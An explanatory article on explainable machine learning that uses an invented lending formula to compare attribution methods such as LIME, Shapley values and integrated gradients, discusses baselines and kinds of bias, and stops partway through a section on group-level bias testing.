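# Explaining machine-learning decisions: finding the main factors, linking inputs to outputs and exposing bias

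## What is an explanation of a machine-learning decision supposed to show?

Explainable machine learning is the field of research on how to make the decisions of machine-learning models understandable to people. A model is a function, learned from data, that turns inputs, called features, into an output such as a score or a decision. A bank's lending model might take an applicant's income, years of employment and postcode as features and return a credit score. Engineers create the model by running a training procedure on a large set of past cases, such as old loans with a record of who repaid. The procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs fit those records, so nobody writes the scoring rules by hand. Employers use such models to help choose whom to interview, and hospitals use them to help choose which patients to refer.

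People often call these models black boxes, a term that covers several different problems. One is secrecy, as when a lender doesn't disclose its model. Selbst and Barocas (2018), in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, distinguish this from inscrutability, where the rules are so many and so entangled that a person couldn't follow them even if the whole model were published. The output may rise and then fall as one input steadily increases, jump at an arbitrary point, or depend on more variables than anyone can keep in mind. Selbst and Barocas also describe models that are easy to read but "nonintuitive", because they rely on a correlation that nobody can make sense of. Their example comes from the legal scholar Paul Ohm, who imagined marketers choosing which shoes to advertise to people based on the fruit they eat at breakfast.

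The difficulties are easier to see in an invented example small enough to check by hand. A lender's model scores applicants on three features, each either 0 or 1: steady income (I), long employment (E) and a favoured postcode (P). The lender approves anyone who scores 70 or more.

score = 20 + 30I + 10E + 20IP

The last term multiplies income by postcode, so it adds 20 points only when an applicant has both.

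| Steady income | Favoured postcode | Score, short employment | Score, long employment | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 20 | 30 | Refuse |
| No | Yes | 20 | 30 | Refuse |
| Yes | No | 50 | 60 | Refuse |
| Yes | Yes | 70 | 80 | Approve |

Long employment adds 10 points to every score but never changes a decision. The postcode is worth 20 points for applicants with a steady income and nothing for anyone else. So even here, we can't say how much the postcode mattered without specifying which applicant we mean and whether we are asking about the score or the decision.

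Advocates of explainable algorithms promise that such systems will name the main factors behind each decision, show how outputs depend on inputs, and expose hidden bias. Different people want different parts of this. Jessica Newman notes in Brookings' *Explainability won't save AI* that a user of a credit-scoring system may want to know only what lowered their score, such as a late payment, while engineers want to find and fix flaws, and policymakers want a safeguard against bias. An explanation that satisfies one of these groups often doesn't satisfy the others.

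### Fifty years of asking for reasons

The first programs that explained themselves used rules written by people. MYCIN, a medical program built at Stanford in the 1970s, advised doctors on infections and antibiotics. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a history by members of the project, Edward Shortliffe added a command that displayed the rule in use to help with debugging, and the team then realised that an English translation of the rule would help doctors too. In 1973 G. Anthony Gorry, who had worked on a kidney-failure program at MIT, argued that experts could improve such programs only if the programs gave reasons in terms a physician could understand. MYCIN soon had two new commands, WHY and HOW. The team later surveyed 200 physicians, who rated good explanations as the most important requirement for a consultation program.

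*Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, reproduces a session between a doctor and the program MYCIN. MYCIN asks whether the patient caught the infection in hospital, and the doctor types WHY. The program displays the rule it is trying to apply: given what it has already established about the organism's stain, shape and use of oxygen, an infection from outside hospital would be strong evidence (0.8 on MYCIN's scale of certainty) for a particular family of bacteria. Typing WHY again shows the larger goal that this rule serves, and typing HOW shows the grounds for a fact already established. These explanations were faithful, meaning that they matched what produced the output, because the program displayed the same rule it was running.

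That turned out to be less than students needed. Clancey, in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, describes an attempt to teach medicine from MYCIN's rules. One of them forbids the antibiotic tetracycline for children under eight. The drug settles in developing bones and blackens the permanent teeth, but the rule contains only the age and the prohibition, so MYCIN could cite it and could not justify it. (Physicians often could not justify the rules they followed either, Clancey found.)

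The hope that listing the factors behind a decision will also expose bias is about half a century old. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 prohibits lenders from discriminating on grounds such as race, sex, religion and marital status, and entitles refused applicants to a statement of specific reasons. As Selbst and Barocas recount, a 1976 Senate report defended the duty to give reasons by arguing that applicants would learn where their credit fell short and that lenders who had to explain themselves would be less inclined to discriminate.

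The required lists of reasons gave applicants little information. The sample form in Regulation B, which implements the Act, offers reasons such as "no credit file" and "length of employment". Under the official commentary, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Comment for 1002.9*, a lender must name factors it actually scored but need not say how or why they counted, so "length of residence" is enough. Selbst and Barocas quote a scoring system from the early years of the Act that gave applicants 39 points for less than six months at their address, 30 for six to seventeen months, and 27 for eighteen months to about three and a half years. Applicants could not get back to 39 until they had stayed seven and a half years. Someone refused for "length of residence" could not tell from that reason whether a longer or shorter stay would have helped.

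Later machine-learning systems lacked the written rules that MYCIN could print. The US Defense Department's research agency, DARPA, launched a programme to address this problem in May 2017. Gunning and Aha write in *DARPA’s Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* that it aimed to create systems that explain their rationale, convey their strengths and weaknesses, and give users a sense of how they will behave in future. DARPA backed work on neural networks with more understandable internal features, models with a readable structure, and "model induction", which means experimenting on a finished model from outside and inferring a simpler approximation of it. Gunning, Vorm and colleagues record in *DARPA’s Explainable AI (XAI) program* that the programme closed in 2021.

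In the same year the US standards institute, NIST, published an attempt to define what all this work should deliver. Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021), in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, propose these requirements:

- **Explanation:** the system supplies evidence or reasons for its outputs or its processes.
- **Meaningful:** the people who receive the explanation can understand it.
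- **Explanation accuracy:** the explanation correctly reflects why the system produced the output, or how the system works.
- **Knowledge limits:** the system operates only under the conditions it was designed for, and only when its confidence is high enough.

A false explanation that is easy to understand would satisfy the first two, but the third requires the explanation to be accurate. Phillips and colleagues distinguish this from the accuracy of the decision. An explanation can correctly report how a model reached a wrong decision, such as refusing somebody who would have repaid, or give a false account of a sound one. They also acknowledge that making an explanation more accurate can make it harder to understand. "You were refused the loan because of your postcode" is easy to understand, and it is true for some applicants to the invented lender, but it omits that the postcode counts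 only in combination with a steady income.

### Three meanings of a decision's motivation

An applicant who asks why they were refused could be asking which inputs affected the output, what the model computed, or what the designers or the training procedure rewarded. Selbst (2017), in *Regulating Inscrutable Systems*, similarly distinguishes what happened in the individual case, how the system makes decisions, and why it makes them that way.

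An applicant to the invented lender has a steady income, long employment and a postcode the lender doesn't favour. The applicant scores 60, and the lender refuses the loan. The postcode was the decisive input. With a favoured one, the same person would have scored 80 and got the loan, and no other single change would have been enough.

Two programs can give every applicant the same score while computing it differently. The formula multiplies I by P, but another program could store the scores of all eight possible applicants and look each one up. Selbst's "how" is broader than the internal computation, since it includes an account of the rules in terms of inputs and outputs alone. Such an account may be all anyone needs to predict decisions. A person can write it out in full for eight possible applicants, but real models have far too many possible inputs for that.

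Neither the formula nor the stored list explains why a favoured postcode should be worth 20 points. Borrowers who lived there may have repaid more often in the training data, or the lender may have trained the model to predict something other than repayment. This is the tetracycline problem again, and Selbst concludes that the reasons for the rules must be found outside the model. Selbst and Barocas look for them in documentation of the development process, including the options that developers considered and dropped. Reading the model still helps, because someone who has seen the postcode term knows to ask the lender about it.

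### Four meanings of bias

"Bias" is used just as loosely. The clearest case is direct use of a protected attribute, a trait such as race or sex on which the law forbids or limits discrimination. A model that took 10 points off every woman's score would be biased in this sense, even if women were approved as often as men because their applications were stronger.

Deleting the attribute may not remove its influence, because other features can be proxies, which carry information about it, as postcodes can about ethnicity. Selbst and Barocas point out that race and sex can be inferred reliably from a rich enough set of data, and that a lender who relied on a known proxy could truthfully name it in a refusal notice. The applicant would then have an accurate list of the main factors but no sign of discrimination. It can also be unclear what should count as a proxy. If two ethnic groups differ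 in how many of their members have steady incomes, then income also carries information about ethnicity, yet few people would want a lender to ignore it. Much of the argument over a suspected proxy is about what else the feature predicts.

Bias can also mean unequal results between groups, whatever the model's inputs are. Suppose that 100 people from each of two ethnic groups apply to the invented lender, all with steady incomes, and that 80 of the first group live in the favoured postcode but only 30 of the second. The lender approves 80 applicants from the first group and 30 from the second, even though its formula doesn't include ethnicity. US employment law has recognised a claim of this kind, called disparate impact, since the Supreme Court's decision in *Griggs v. Duke Power* in 1971. An employer can defend the practice by showing a legitimate business reason, unless an equally effective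 and less discriminatory alternative exists. Explanations of single decisions are poor evidence of this kind of bias, because a refused applicant sees only one outcome and the disparity is in the approval rates.

The remaining meaning concerns the prediction target, the quantity that the designers chose for the model to predict. For lenders, Selbst frames the choice as "creditworthiness or maximum profit?" If late fees make slow payers profitable, a model trained to predict profit could accurately rank struggling borrowers above prompt ones. If the struggling borrowers come mostly from one group, the harm falls on that group. A perfectly faithful explanation would give the model's real factors and their weights, but the fault would remain because it lies in the designers' choice of target.

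### Levels of access and kinds of explanation

Which of these things an investigator can check depends partly on how much access the model's owner allows. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) defines the levels of access. Black-box access lets the investigator only query the model and see its outputs. This is enough for input-output analysis, which studies a model only by choosing or observing its inputs and recording its outputs. White-box access lets the investigator inspect and change the model's weights, which are the numbers set by training, and its activations, which are the intermediate values it computes for each input. Grey-box access gives a partial view of these internals. Outside-the-box access covers how people made the model and how they use it, and includes training data, source code, documentation and the developer's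 own test results.

More of one kind of access does not substitute for another. Casper and colleagues argue that an auditor who has all of a model's weights still needs outside-the-box access to evaluate the training data or the developers' methods. For the invented lender, an auditor could learn from queries that postcode matters and from the formula that the model uses multiplication, but would need the lender's records to find out what the model had learned to predict and whose loans it had learned from.

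A decision can be explained by reading the model itself or by applying a separate method after training. The first way requires an interpretable model, which is simple enough for a person to read directly, like the lender's formula. The second produces a post-hoc explanation. Phillips and colleagues note that many post-hoc methods work without access to the model's interior, provided they can query it on any chosen input. Feature attribution, for example, gives each feature a number for its share in an output, and methods differ in how they calculate that share. A counterfactual explanation states a small change to the inputs that would have changed the decision, such as "with a favoured postcode you would have got the loan".

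Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, argue that counterfactual explanations resemble the reasons that US lenders have long had to give. Both highlight a few relevant features and withhold the rest. Both also work for models of any complexity without requiring the owner to disclose the model, which largely explains their appeal to businesses.

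The line between interpretable and opaque models is blurred. Belle and Papantonis (2021), in *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning*, class short sets of rules and small decision trees as transparent because a person can work through them to the model's answer. A model made of thousands of simple rules is too large for a person to work through, even though each rule is clear.

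## How do algorithms work out which factors mattered most?

The obvious way to measure a feature's share in an output is to remove the feature and see how much the output changes, but these changes may not add up to the right total when features interact. Suppose an applicant to the invented lender has a steady income, long employment and a favoured postcode, and scores 80, while someone with none of the three scores 20. Setting the first applicant's income to 0 lowers the score by 50 points, setting employment to 0 lowers it by 10, and setting postcode to 0 lowers it by 20. These losses total 80, although the two applicants are only 60 points apart. Adding each feature on its own to the second applicant gives too small a total, because income adds 30 points, employment 10 and postcode none, which makes 40. The totals differ because the lender gives 20 points only when income and postcode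 are both present, so removing features one at a time counts those points twice and adding them one at a time leaves them out.

Attribution methods differ in how they divide joint effects among features and in what they substitute for a feature they remove. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) shows that 26 existing explanation methods all work by simulating feature removal in some way.

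### LIME: fitting a simple formula around one case

LIME (short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations") comes from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*. A complicated function can look almost straight over a short enough stretch, so LIME fits a linear formula to the model's behaviour near one case and uses the coefficients as the attribution. It needs only black-box access, and proceeds as follows:

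1. Describe the case as a list of on/off switches that a person can understand. For a text, each switch stands for a word. For an image, it stands for a patch of similar pixels, which turns grey when the switch is off.
2. Make many altered copies of the case, with randomly chosen switches turned off.
3. Run the model on each copy and record its output.
4. Give more weight to the copies that are closest to the original.
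5. Fit a linear formula to the weighted outputs, using no more than a fixed number of features, K.

In symbols, LIME looks for the formula g that minimises

Σ π(z) × [f(z) − g(z′)]², where π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

Here f(z) is the model's output for an altered copy z, and z′ is the copy's list of switches. D(x, z) is the distance between the copy and the original case x, and σ controls how quickly the weight falls as that distance grows.

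For the applicant who scores 80, there are eight possible copies. Suppose LIME uses each of them once, and each switch turned off divides a copy's weight by four. The best-fitting formula is then 7.2 + 46I + 10E + 16P, so postcode gets 16 points. If all eight copies have equal weight, the best fit is 15 + 40I + 10E + 10P, and postcode gets 10. The user's choice of σ therefore affects the answer. The first formula gives this applicant 79.2 and the second gives 75, so neither exactly matches the actual score of 80.

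Even a rough fit can be informative. Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to a model that classified newsgroup messages as being about Christianity or atheism. The model was 94% accurate on messages it hadn't seen in training, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism group.

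LIME also has weaknesses. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that no set of greyed-out patches can express why a model classes sepia-toned photographs as "retro". The random copies are another weakness, because each run draws different ones. Ribeiro and colleagues considered the method fairly robust to this, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) treats the sampling as a source of uncertainty that users shouldn't overlook.

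### Shapley values: averaging over every order

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley published a rule in 1953 for dividing the winnings of a cooperative game among its players. The players join one at a time, and each gets credit for the resulting increase in winnings. Because that increase depends on who has already joined, the rule averages each player's credit over all possible orders. To explain a model, we treat the features as players and the output as the winnings. A feature "joins" when it changes from its baseline value to its value in the case being explained.

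The invented lender has three features, so there are six orders. The table starts from a baseline of all zeros, which scores 20.

| Order of joining | Credit to income | Credit to employment | Credit to postcode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, employment, postcode | 30 | 10 | 20 |
| Income, postcode, employment | 30 | 10 | 20 |
| Employment, income, postcode | 30 | 10 | 20 |
| Employment, postcode, income | 50 | 10 | 0 |
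| Postcode, income, employment | 50 | 10 | 0 |
| Postcode, employment, income | 50 | 10 | 0 |
| **Average (Shapley value)** | **40** | **10** | **10** |

Whichever of income and postcode joins second collects the 20 joint points, so on average each gets half. The general formula for feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

M is the number of features, and the sum runs over every group S that leaves out feature i. The quantity v(S) is the model's output when the features in S have their actual values and the rest are removed. The fraction of factorials is the share of feature orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i.

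Banks meet the same problem when they explain why a forecast changed between two runs. They usually replace the old inputs with the new ones in sequence and note how the forecast changes at each step. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026) points out that these changes add up exactly to the whole difference in any order, but the amount attributed to the same input can vary greatly with the order. Averaging over all orders avoids having to choose one arbitrarily.

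SHAP ("Shapley additive explanations") is the best-known application of this idea to machine learning. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) observe that LIME and five other methods all explain a prediction as a starting value plus one number for each feature that is present. They prove that, for a given definition of removing a feature, only the Shapley values satisfy three conditions. The starting value and the features' numbers must add up to the model's output, and a missing feature must get zero. If the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whichever other features are present, its number must not fall.

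Lundberg and Lee also found the weights that would make LIME's regression return Shapley values, a technique they named Kernel SHAP. With k of the M switches on, a copy should have the weight

(M − 1) / [ (M choose k) × k × (M − k) ]

For three features, this gives each of the six mixed copies a weight of one third. The copies with every switch on or every switch off get infinite weight, so the formula must give exactly 80 for the first and 20 for the second. The resulting formula is 20 + 40I + 10E + 10P, which matches the table.

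### Integrated gradients: following a path from the baseline

A gradient measures how fast the output changes as one input changes slightly. It can be misleading when the output has levelled off. Suppose an output rises steadily from 0 to 1 as an input goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At an input of 2, the gradient is zero, even though the input caused the entire rise.

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, solve this by adding up the gradient along the whole straight line from a baseline b to the case x. Their method, integrated gradients, defines the attribution to feature i as

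φᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [ ∂f(b + α(x − b)) / ∂xᵢ ] dα

The number α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual case. To try this on the lender's formula, we have to let the features take fractional values. The gradient for income is then 30 + 20α, which averages 40 over the path. The gradient for postcode is 20α, which averages 10, and the gradient for employment is always 10. These averages equal the Shapley values.

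Integrated gradients and Shapley values don't always agree. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that returns the smaller of two inputs, with a baseline of (0, 0) and a case of (1, 3). The first input is always the smaller along the straight path between these points, so integrated gradients gives it all the credit for the output of 1, while Shapley values give each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either answer "somewhat subjective", but argue that integrated gradients is the only method of its type that treats interchangeable features equally. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, report that other researchers have since found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and offer four other sets of conditions that do identify the method uniquely.

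The method needs access to the model's gradients, which usually means white-box access. It suits neural networks, including those that process text. A text network converts each word or piece of a word (a token) into a list of numbers, which Sundararajan and colleagues set to zero for the baseline. In a model that predicted what type of answer a question called for, the attributions highlighted sensible cues, such as "how many" for a numeric answer. They also showed that the model used the name "charles" as a spurious sign of a yes/no question.

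In an English-to-German translation system, researchers attributed each output token separately to the tokens of the English sentence, and "morgen" was attributed mostly to "morning". Language models also write one token at a time, so such an attribution explains the choice of one token, given everything before it. A paragraph of a hundred tokens would need a hundred attributions, and someone would still have to decide which of them contained the reason for a decision.

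### Two properties: completeness and linearity

Both SHAP and integrated gradients are complete, which means that the attributions add up to the difference between the output being explained and the output at the baseline:

φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ_M = f(x) − f(b)

For the applicant above, 40 + 10 + 10 = 80 − 20. If the baseline is a set of cases, their average output replaces f(b). LIME does not guarantee completeness, which matters most when the output is an amount, such as an insurance premium, and people want every part of it accounted for.

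Both methods are also linear. If a model h is a weighted sum of two others, h = a·f + c·g, then its attributions are the same weighted sum of theirs:

φᵢ(h) = a·φᵢ(f) + c·φᵢ(g)

Linearity lets us explain the lender's formula one term at a time. The term 30I gives 30 points to income, 10E gives 10 to employment, and 20IP gives 10 each to income and postcode. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) uses a narrower definition, in which linearity applies only to models that add up a separate function of each feature. It also proves that attributions with these two properties can be no better than guesswork at predicting how a model responds to a change.

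The properties don't determine which output to explain. If we explain the lender's decision instead of the score, with 1 for approval and 0 for refusal, the function is I × P. Income and postcode each get one half of the credit for the approval. Employment gets nothing, although it tied with postcode for second place in explaining the score.

### The choice of baseline

The attribution also changes if we compare the same applicant with a different baseline. One possible baseline is the applicant who scored 60 and whom the lender refused for lack of a favoured postcode. The two people differ only in postcode, so postcode gets all 20 points of the difference between their scores and the other features get none.

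Postcode accounts for 10 of the 60 points between the applicant's score of 80 and the first baseline's score of 20, but for all 20 points between 80 and the second baseline's score of 60. Both results are correct because they explain different comparisons. The first baseline is someone with none of these advantages, and the second is someone with the same income and employment as the applicant. A person who suspects that the lender discriminates by neighbourhood is asking about the second comparison.

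In *The Explanation Game*, Merrick and Taly (2019) argue that the person who wants the explanation should deliberately choose what to compare the decision with. They trained a model to predict default on loans from the online platform Lending Club, and set it to accept the safest 15% of applications. It gave one high-income borrower a risk score of 0.28 and rejected the application. The average score was 0.14 for all applicants and 0.05 for accepted ones.

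| Feature | Attribution, compared with all applicants | Attribution, compared with accepted applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Recently opened accounts | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Address | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Debt relative to income | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Credit score | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Income | 0.00 | 0.02 |

In the first comparison, debt, credit score and income seem irrelevant. The second comparison excludes other rejected applicants and shows that all three counted against the borrower.

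A different comparison group can even change which factor ranks first. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026) describes a simulated applicant who had recently fallen seriously behind on payments and was using 53% of the available revolving credit, such as credit cards. When the applicant was compared with a broad sample of people who had narrowly passed, missed payments were the largest factor. A second comparison used people who had narrowly passed despite more similar payment histories. They used 27% of their revolving credit on average, and revolving credit use became the largest factor. The Shapley formula gives no basis for preferring either group, so a lender could change the main reason it gives for a refusal without altering the model or the applicant's record.

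Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that represents the absence of any signal, such as a black image. An equivalent is hard to find for a loan application, where an income of zero, for example, is an extreme value. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) notes that data in tables rarely offers a neutral baseline, and that using zero, the mean or the median can fundamentally change the attribution.

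*Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?* (2026) recommends using the same baseline when comparing attributions between groups. Its example has two people with incomes of 60 and 62, both measured from a baseline of 50. The differences are 10 and 12, so the attributions to income are close. If we measured the second person's income from a separate group average of, say, 40, the difference would be 22, and the model would appear to treat the two people very differently.

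Many implementations avoid choosing a single baseline by averaging over a large set of reference cases. Merrick and Taly prove that, when the reference values are drawn independently of the case being explained, the result is the average of the attributions from all the individual comparisons. This average can hide large effects that cancel out. In their example, a model predicted that people would rent 210 bicycles in a certain hour. The time of day had an average attribution of only 3 bicycles, against 47 for temperature. Yet in more than 60% of the individual comparisons, the time of day had the largest effect of any feature. It raised the prediction relative to some reference hours and lowered it relative to others.

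### What removing a feature means

Most models can't run with an input missing, so an explanation method has to fill in a value. When the reference is a whole population, there are two main ways to do this. Independent removal draws the missing values from the whole population, regardless of the case's remaining features. Conditional removal draws them only from people who match the case on those features. The two give the same results if the features are unrelated, which is rare in real data.

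Merrick and Taly show the difference with an imaginary removals company. Of its applicants, 10% are women who don't lift well, 40% are men who don't lift well, and 50% are men who do. The company's model recommends every man and no woman. For a man who lifts well, the output is 1 and the average across applicants is 0.9, which leaves 0.1 to attribute. Independent removal attributes all of it to sex and nothing to lifting. Conditional removal attributes 0.05 to each, because every good lifter in this population is a man, so knowing that someone lifts well is enough to predict a recommendation. The conditional attribution therefore makes the model appear to rely equally on sex and lifting ability, when it uses only sex.

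Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, defend independent removal on causal grounds. They argue that to find out what an input does, we should set it to a value and leave the other inputs unaffected. An experimenter can change a program's inputs one at a time, even though lifting and sex go together in the outside world. Lundberg and Lee had defined SHAP using conditional removal and treated independent removal as a convenient approximation, but Janzing and colleagues argue that independent removal is the right method.

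The main objection to independent removal is that it creates impossible cases. It might combine one person's credit limit with another's balance and a third's rate of use, even though the rate is the balance divided by the limit. The model was not trained on such records, so its output for them may be meaningless. Sudjianto and Burakov deal with this example by replacing all three values as a block. Conditional removal produces more realistic cases, but *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) points out that it requires a further model of how the features are related. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) takes a third approach, which uses knowledge of which features affect which others and separates a feature's direct effect from its effect through other features.

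In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) tested both kinds of removal. They trained a model on Lending Club data to predict loan defaults, used each kind of removal to rank every applicant's features by attribution, and then set the top-ranked features to their average values one after another. The predicted risk fell much further when they followed the ranking from independent removal. The test almost inevitably favours that method, because changing a feature that the model doesn't use can't affect the output. Still, a refused applicant would want to know which changes would lower their predicted risk, and the test measures this.

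Chen and colleagues' second test concerned discovering facts about the world. They simulated a drug response that depended on 40 genes out of 1,000 and trained a model that tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and drop the others. Conditional removal recovered more of the 40 genes than independent removal because it spreads credit to correlated genes that the model left out. They conclude that independent removal better reflects the model, while conditional removal better reflects the data.

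Conditional and independent attribution are both useful for detecting bias. Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict deaths within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. Conditional attribution gave some of the credit to body mass index, which wasn't an input, because it is correlated with the inputs. The researchers suggest that the same effect could reveal a model's hidden dependence on a protected attribute that its developers had deleted. In the example of the invented lender, conditional attribution could credit ethnicity if ethnic groups were unevenly spread across postcodes, while independent attribution would give it exactly zero. But conditional attribution can also understate direct discrimination, as in the removals company example, so an investigator should look at both.

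These choices weaken the claim that Shapley values are the uniquely correct attribution, because the uniqueness proof applies only after someone has decided how to remove features and what to compare with. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) says that the different versions give such different results that uniqueness becomes meaningless. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of the field, reaches a similar conclusion: "There is no assumption-free feature-attribution method." It proposes that anyone who publishes an attribution should also publish the assumptions behind it.

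### Computing costs and shortcuts

Exact Shapley values require the model's output for every possible subset of features, and the number of subsets doubles with each feature added. Three features need 8 outputs for each baseline, 20 need about a million, and 30 need about a billion. Combining features into groups reduces the number of outputs needed. Sudjianto and Burakov use six groups, which takes 64 outputs per reference person, or 3,200 per applicant with the 50 reference people used in the simulation. Grouping also loses detail, since a large attribution to revolving credit doesn't show whether the problem was a high balance or a low limit.

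Another remedy is to sample. *Learning about Markets from Models* (2026) studies a hiring platform whose models predict the probability that a new employee will leave within 90 days. The inputs are test results in seven areas, each with an overall score and six component items, and the study treats each area as one player. To find an area's contribution for one applicant, it picks a past application at random from a pool of 172,242 and replaces that application's results in a random selection of the other areas with the applicant's. It then does the same for the area in question and records how much the prediction changes. The area's attribution is the average change over 500 such draws.

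Sampling introduces error, which many explanations don't report. With 100 reference cases, Merrick and Taly's 95% confidence interval for the effect of the time of day on bicycle rentals ran from −36 to 15, too wide to tell whether the effect was positive or negative. Using the full test set narrowed it to between 0 and 5.1.

Other shortcuts use the structure of a particular kind of model. In a linear model with independent removal, a feature's Shapley value is its coefficient multiplied by the difference between the feature's value and its average, so it takes very little computation. *midr* (2025) describes Tree SHAP, which works only on models made of decision trees, as a common alternative to the general-purpose Kernel SHAP.

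Integrated gradients needs far less computation than Shapley values for inputs with many parts. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 gradient calculations usually brought the total within 5% of the correct figure, although their translation system needed 100 to 1,000. For an image of 100 by 100 pixels, following just one Shapley order would take 10,000 runs of the model. LIME's running time depends on the number of altered copies and the speed of the model. In 2016 Ribeiro and colleagues needed under three seconds on a laptop to explain a prediction from a collection of 1,000 decision trees, and about ten minutes for one from a large image network.

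### From single decisions to an overall ranking

An engineer or regulator may want to know which features matter most across all decisions. The usual approach is to compute attributions for many cases and average their absolute values for each feature.

The invented lender shows why the signs must be removed before averaging. Suppose all eight possible applicants are equally common and each is compared with the whole set, whose average score is 45. For someone with a steady income, the Shapley value of postcode is +7.5 if the postcode is favoured and −7.5 if it isn't. Without a steady income, it is +2.5 or −2.5. These values average zero, as do those for income and employment. With the signs removed, the averages are 20 for income, 5 for employment and 5 for postcode.

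So employment and postcode tie for second place, even though employment never changes a decision and postcode determines the outcome for everyone with a steady income. The ranking measures influence on the score across the whole population, so a feature that decides the outcome for one group can rank low. SP-LIME, an alternative from Ribeiro and colleagues, preserves some of the variation between cases. It selects a small set of cases whose explanations together represent the model's behaviour, and shows them to the user one by one.

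Rankings can also change when developers retrain a model. *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025) trained 100 models to predict credit-card default. The customer's credit limit ranked first in 96 of them and second in the other four. The middle of the ranking was much less stable, and one indicator of past repayment ranged from 15th to 61st. Correlated features also make rankings less reliable, because SHAP may divide the importance between them or give one a positive value and the other a negative one. To deal with this, *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) found strongly correlated pairs among the top 25 features and removed the lower-ranked feature in each pair unless it was in the top ten.

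### Factors that matter only in combination

A single number per feature can't show that the lender's postcode bonus depends on income. The formula 20 + 40I + 10E + 10P, in which a favoured postcode adds 10 points whatever the applicant's income, would give the same Shapley values of 40, 10 and 10. But it would give an applicant with a favoured postcode and no steady income 10 points more than the real formula does.

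Najafi, Luo and Liu (2025), in *Feature-Function Curvature Analysis*, add a separate measure of interaction. They calculate how much the gradient for one feature changes as another feature changes, which mathematicians call a mixed second derivative:

Interaction of feature i = Σ over j ≠ i of the average of |∂²f / ∂xᵢ∂xⱼ|

This gives 20 for income, 20 for postcode and 0 for employment with the lender's formula, and 0 for all three with the alternative formula. The measure therefore distinguishes two models with identical Shapley values for this applicant. Najafi and colleagues also report the average size of each feature's gradient. This closely matched the ranking from SHAP on a standard set of Californian housing data (a correlation of 0.96).

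They tested the interaction measure on invented loan data in which two features worked only as a pair. A neural network large enough to learn the pattern showed strong interaction between those two features and no others. A smaller network, which had learned the data badly, gave muddled results. The measure describes what a model has learned, so it can't reveal a relationship in the data that the model has missed. It also takes a lot of computation, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of features. Najafi and colleagues say the full calculation is impossible for some models with very many inputs.

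## How can changing or comparing inputs reveal bias?

Changing an input is the most direct way to look for bias. In a paired test, an investigator compares the responses to two cases that differ only in one trait, such as race. Researchers used such tests on people long before they used them on models. According to the textbook chapter *Testing discrimination in practice*, the US housing department pioneered them in the 1970s to study how minority home buyers and renters fared. Ian Ayres and Peter Siegelman later sent 38 testers to about 150 car dealerships, in pairs that differed in race or gender. The testers in each pair wore similar clothes, followed the same script and bargained for the same model of car. Dealers' final offers to Black men were about $1,100 higher than those to white men.

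Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan tested employers for bias by answering job advertisements with fictitious CVs that were identical except for the name. CVs with names such as Emily and Greg received 50% more invitations to interview than those with names such as Lakisha and Jamal. Eight extra years of experience had about the same effect. Critics objected that a name is an imperfect signal of race, because some employers may not have noticed it and others may have read it as a sign of social class.

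A model is easier to test than an employer, because an investigator with black-box access can run the same record twice and change one entry. For n applicants, the average effect of changing a trait from b to a is

average paired difference = (1/n) × Σ [ f(xᵢ, a) − f(xᵢ, b) ]

Here f(xᵢ, a) is the output for applicant i's record with the trait set to a. For the invented lender's postcode, the average difference is 10 points across the eight possible applicants, because the postcode affects the scores of only half of them. If a model added 10 points to half the women's scores and subtracted 10 from the other half's, the average difference would be zero, so the individual differences are worth checking too.

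Bias in models that read text can be tested by changing the name in the input and comparing the outputs. Kusner and Loftus (2020), in *The Long Road to Fairer Algorithms*, suggest testing online treatment recommendations with two patient profiles, one with a name common among Americans of Chinese descent and the other with a name common among Americans of African descent. Identical recommendations would rule out only the name as a source of bias, and a language model that passes with a few chosen names could still fail on other prompts.

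### Comparing groups instead of pairs

A paired test on ethnicity finds nothing in the invented lender's model, because ethnicity is not an input. Suppose again that 80% of one ethnic group (A) and 30% of another (B) live in favoured postcodes, but that only half of each group has a steady income, independently of postcode. The approval rates are then

Group A: 0.5 × 0.8 = 40%  
Group B: 0.5 × 0.3 = 15%

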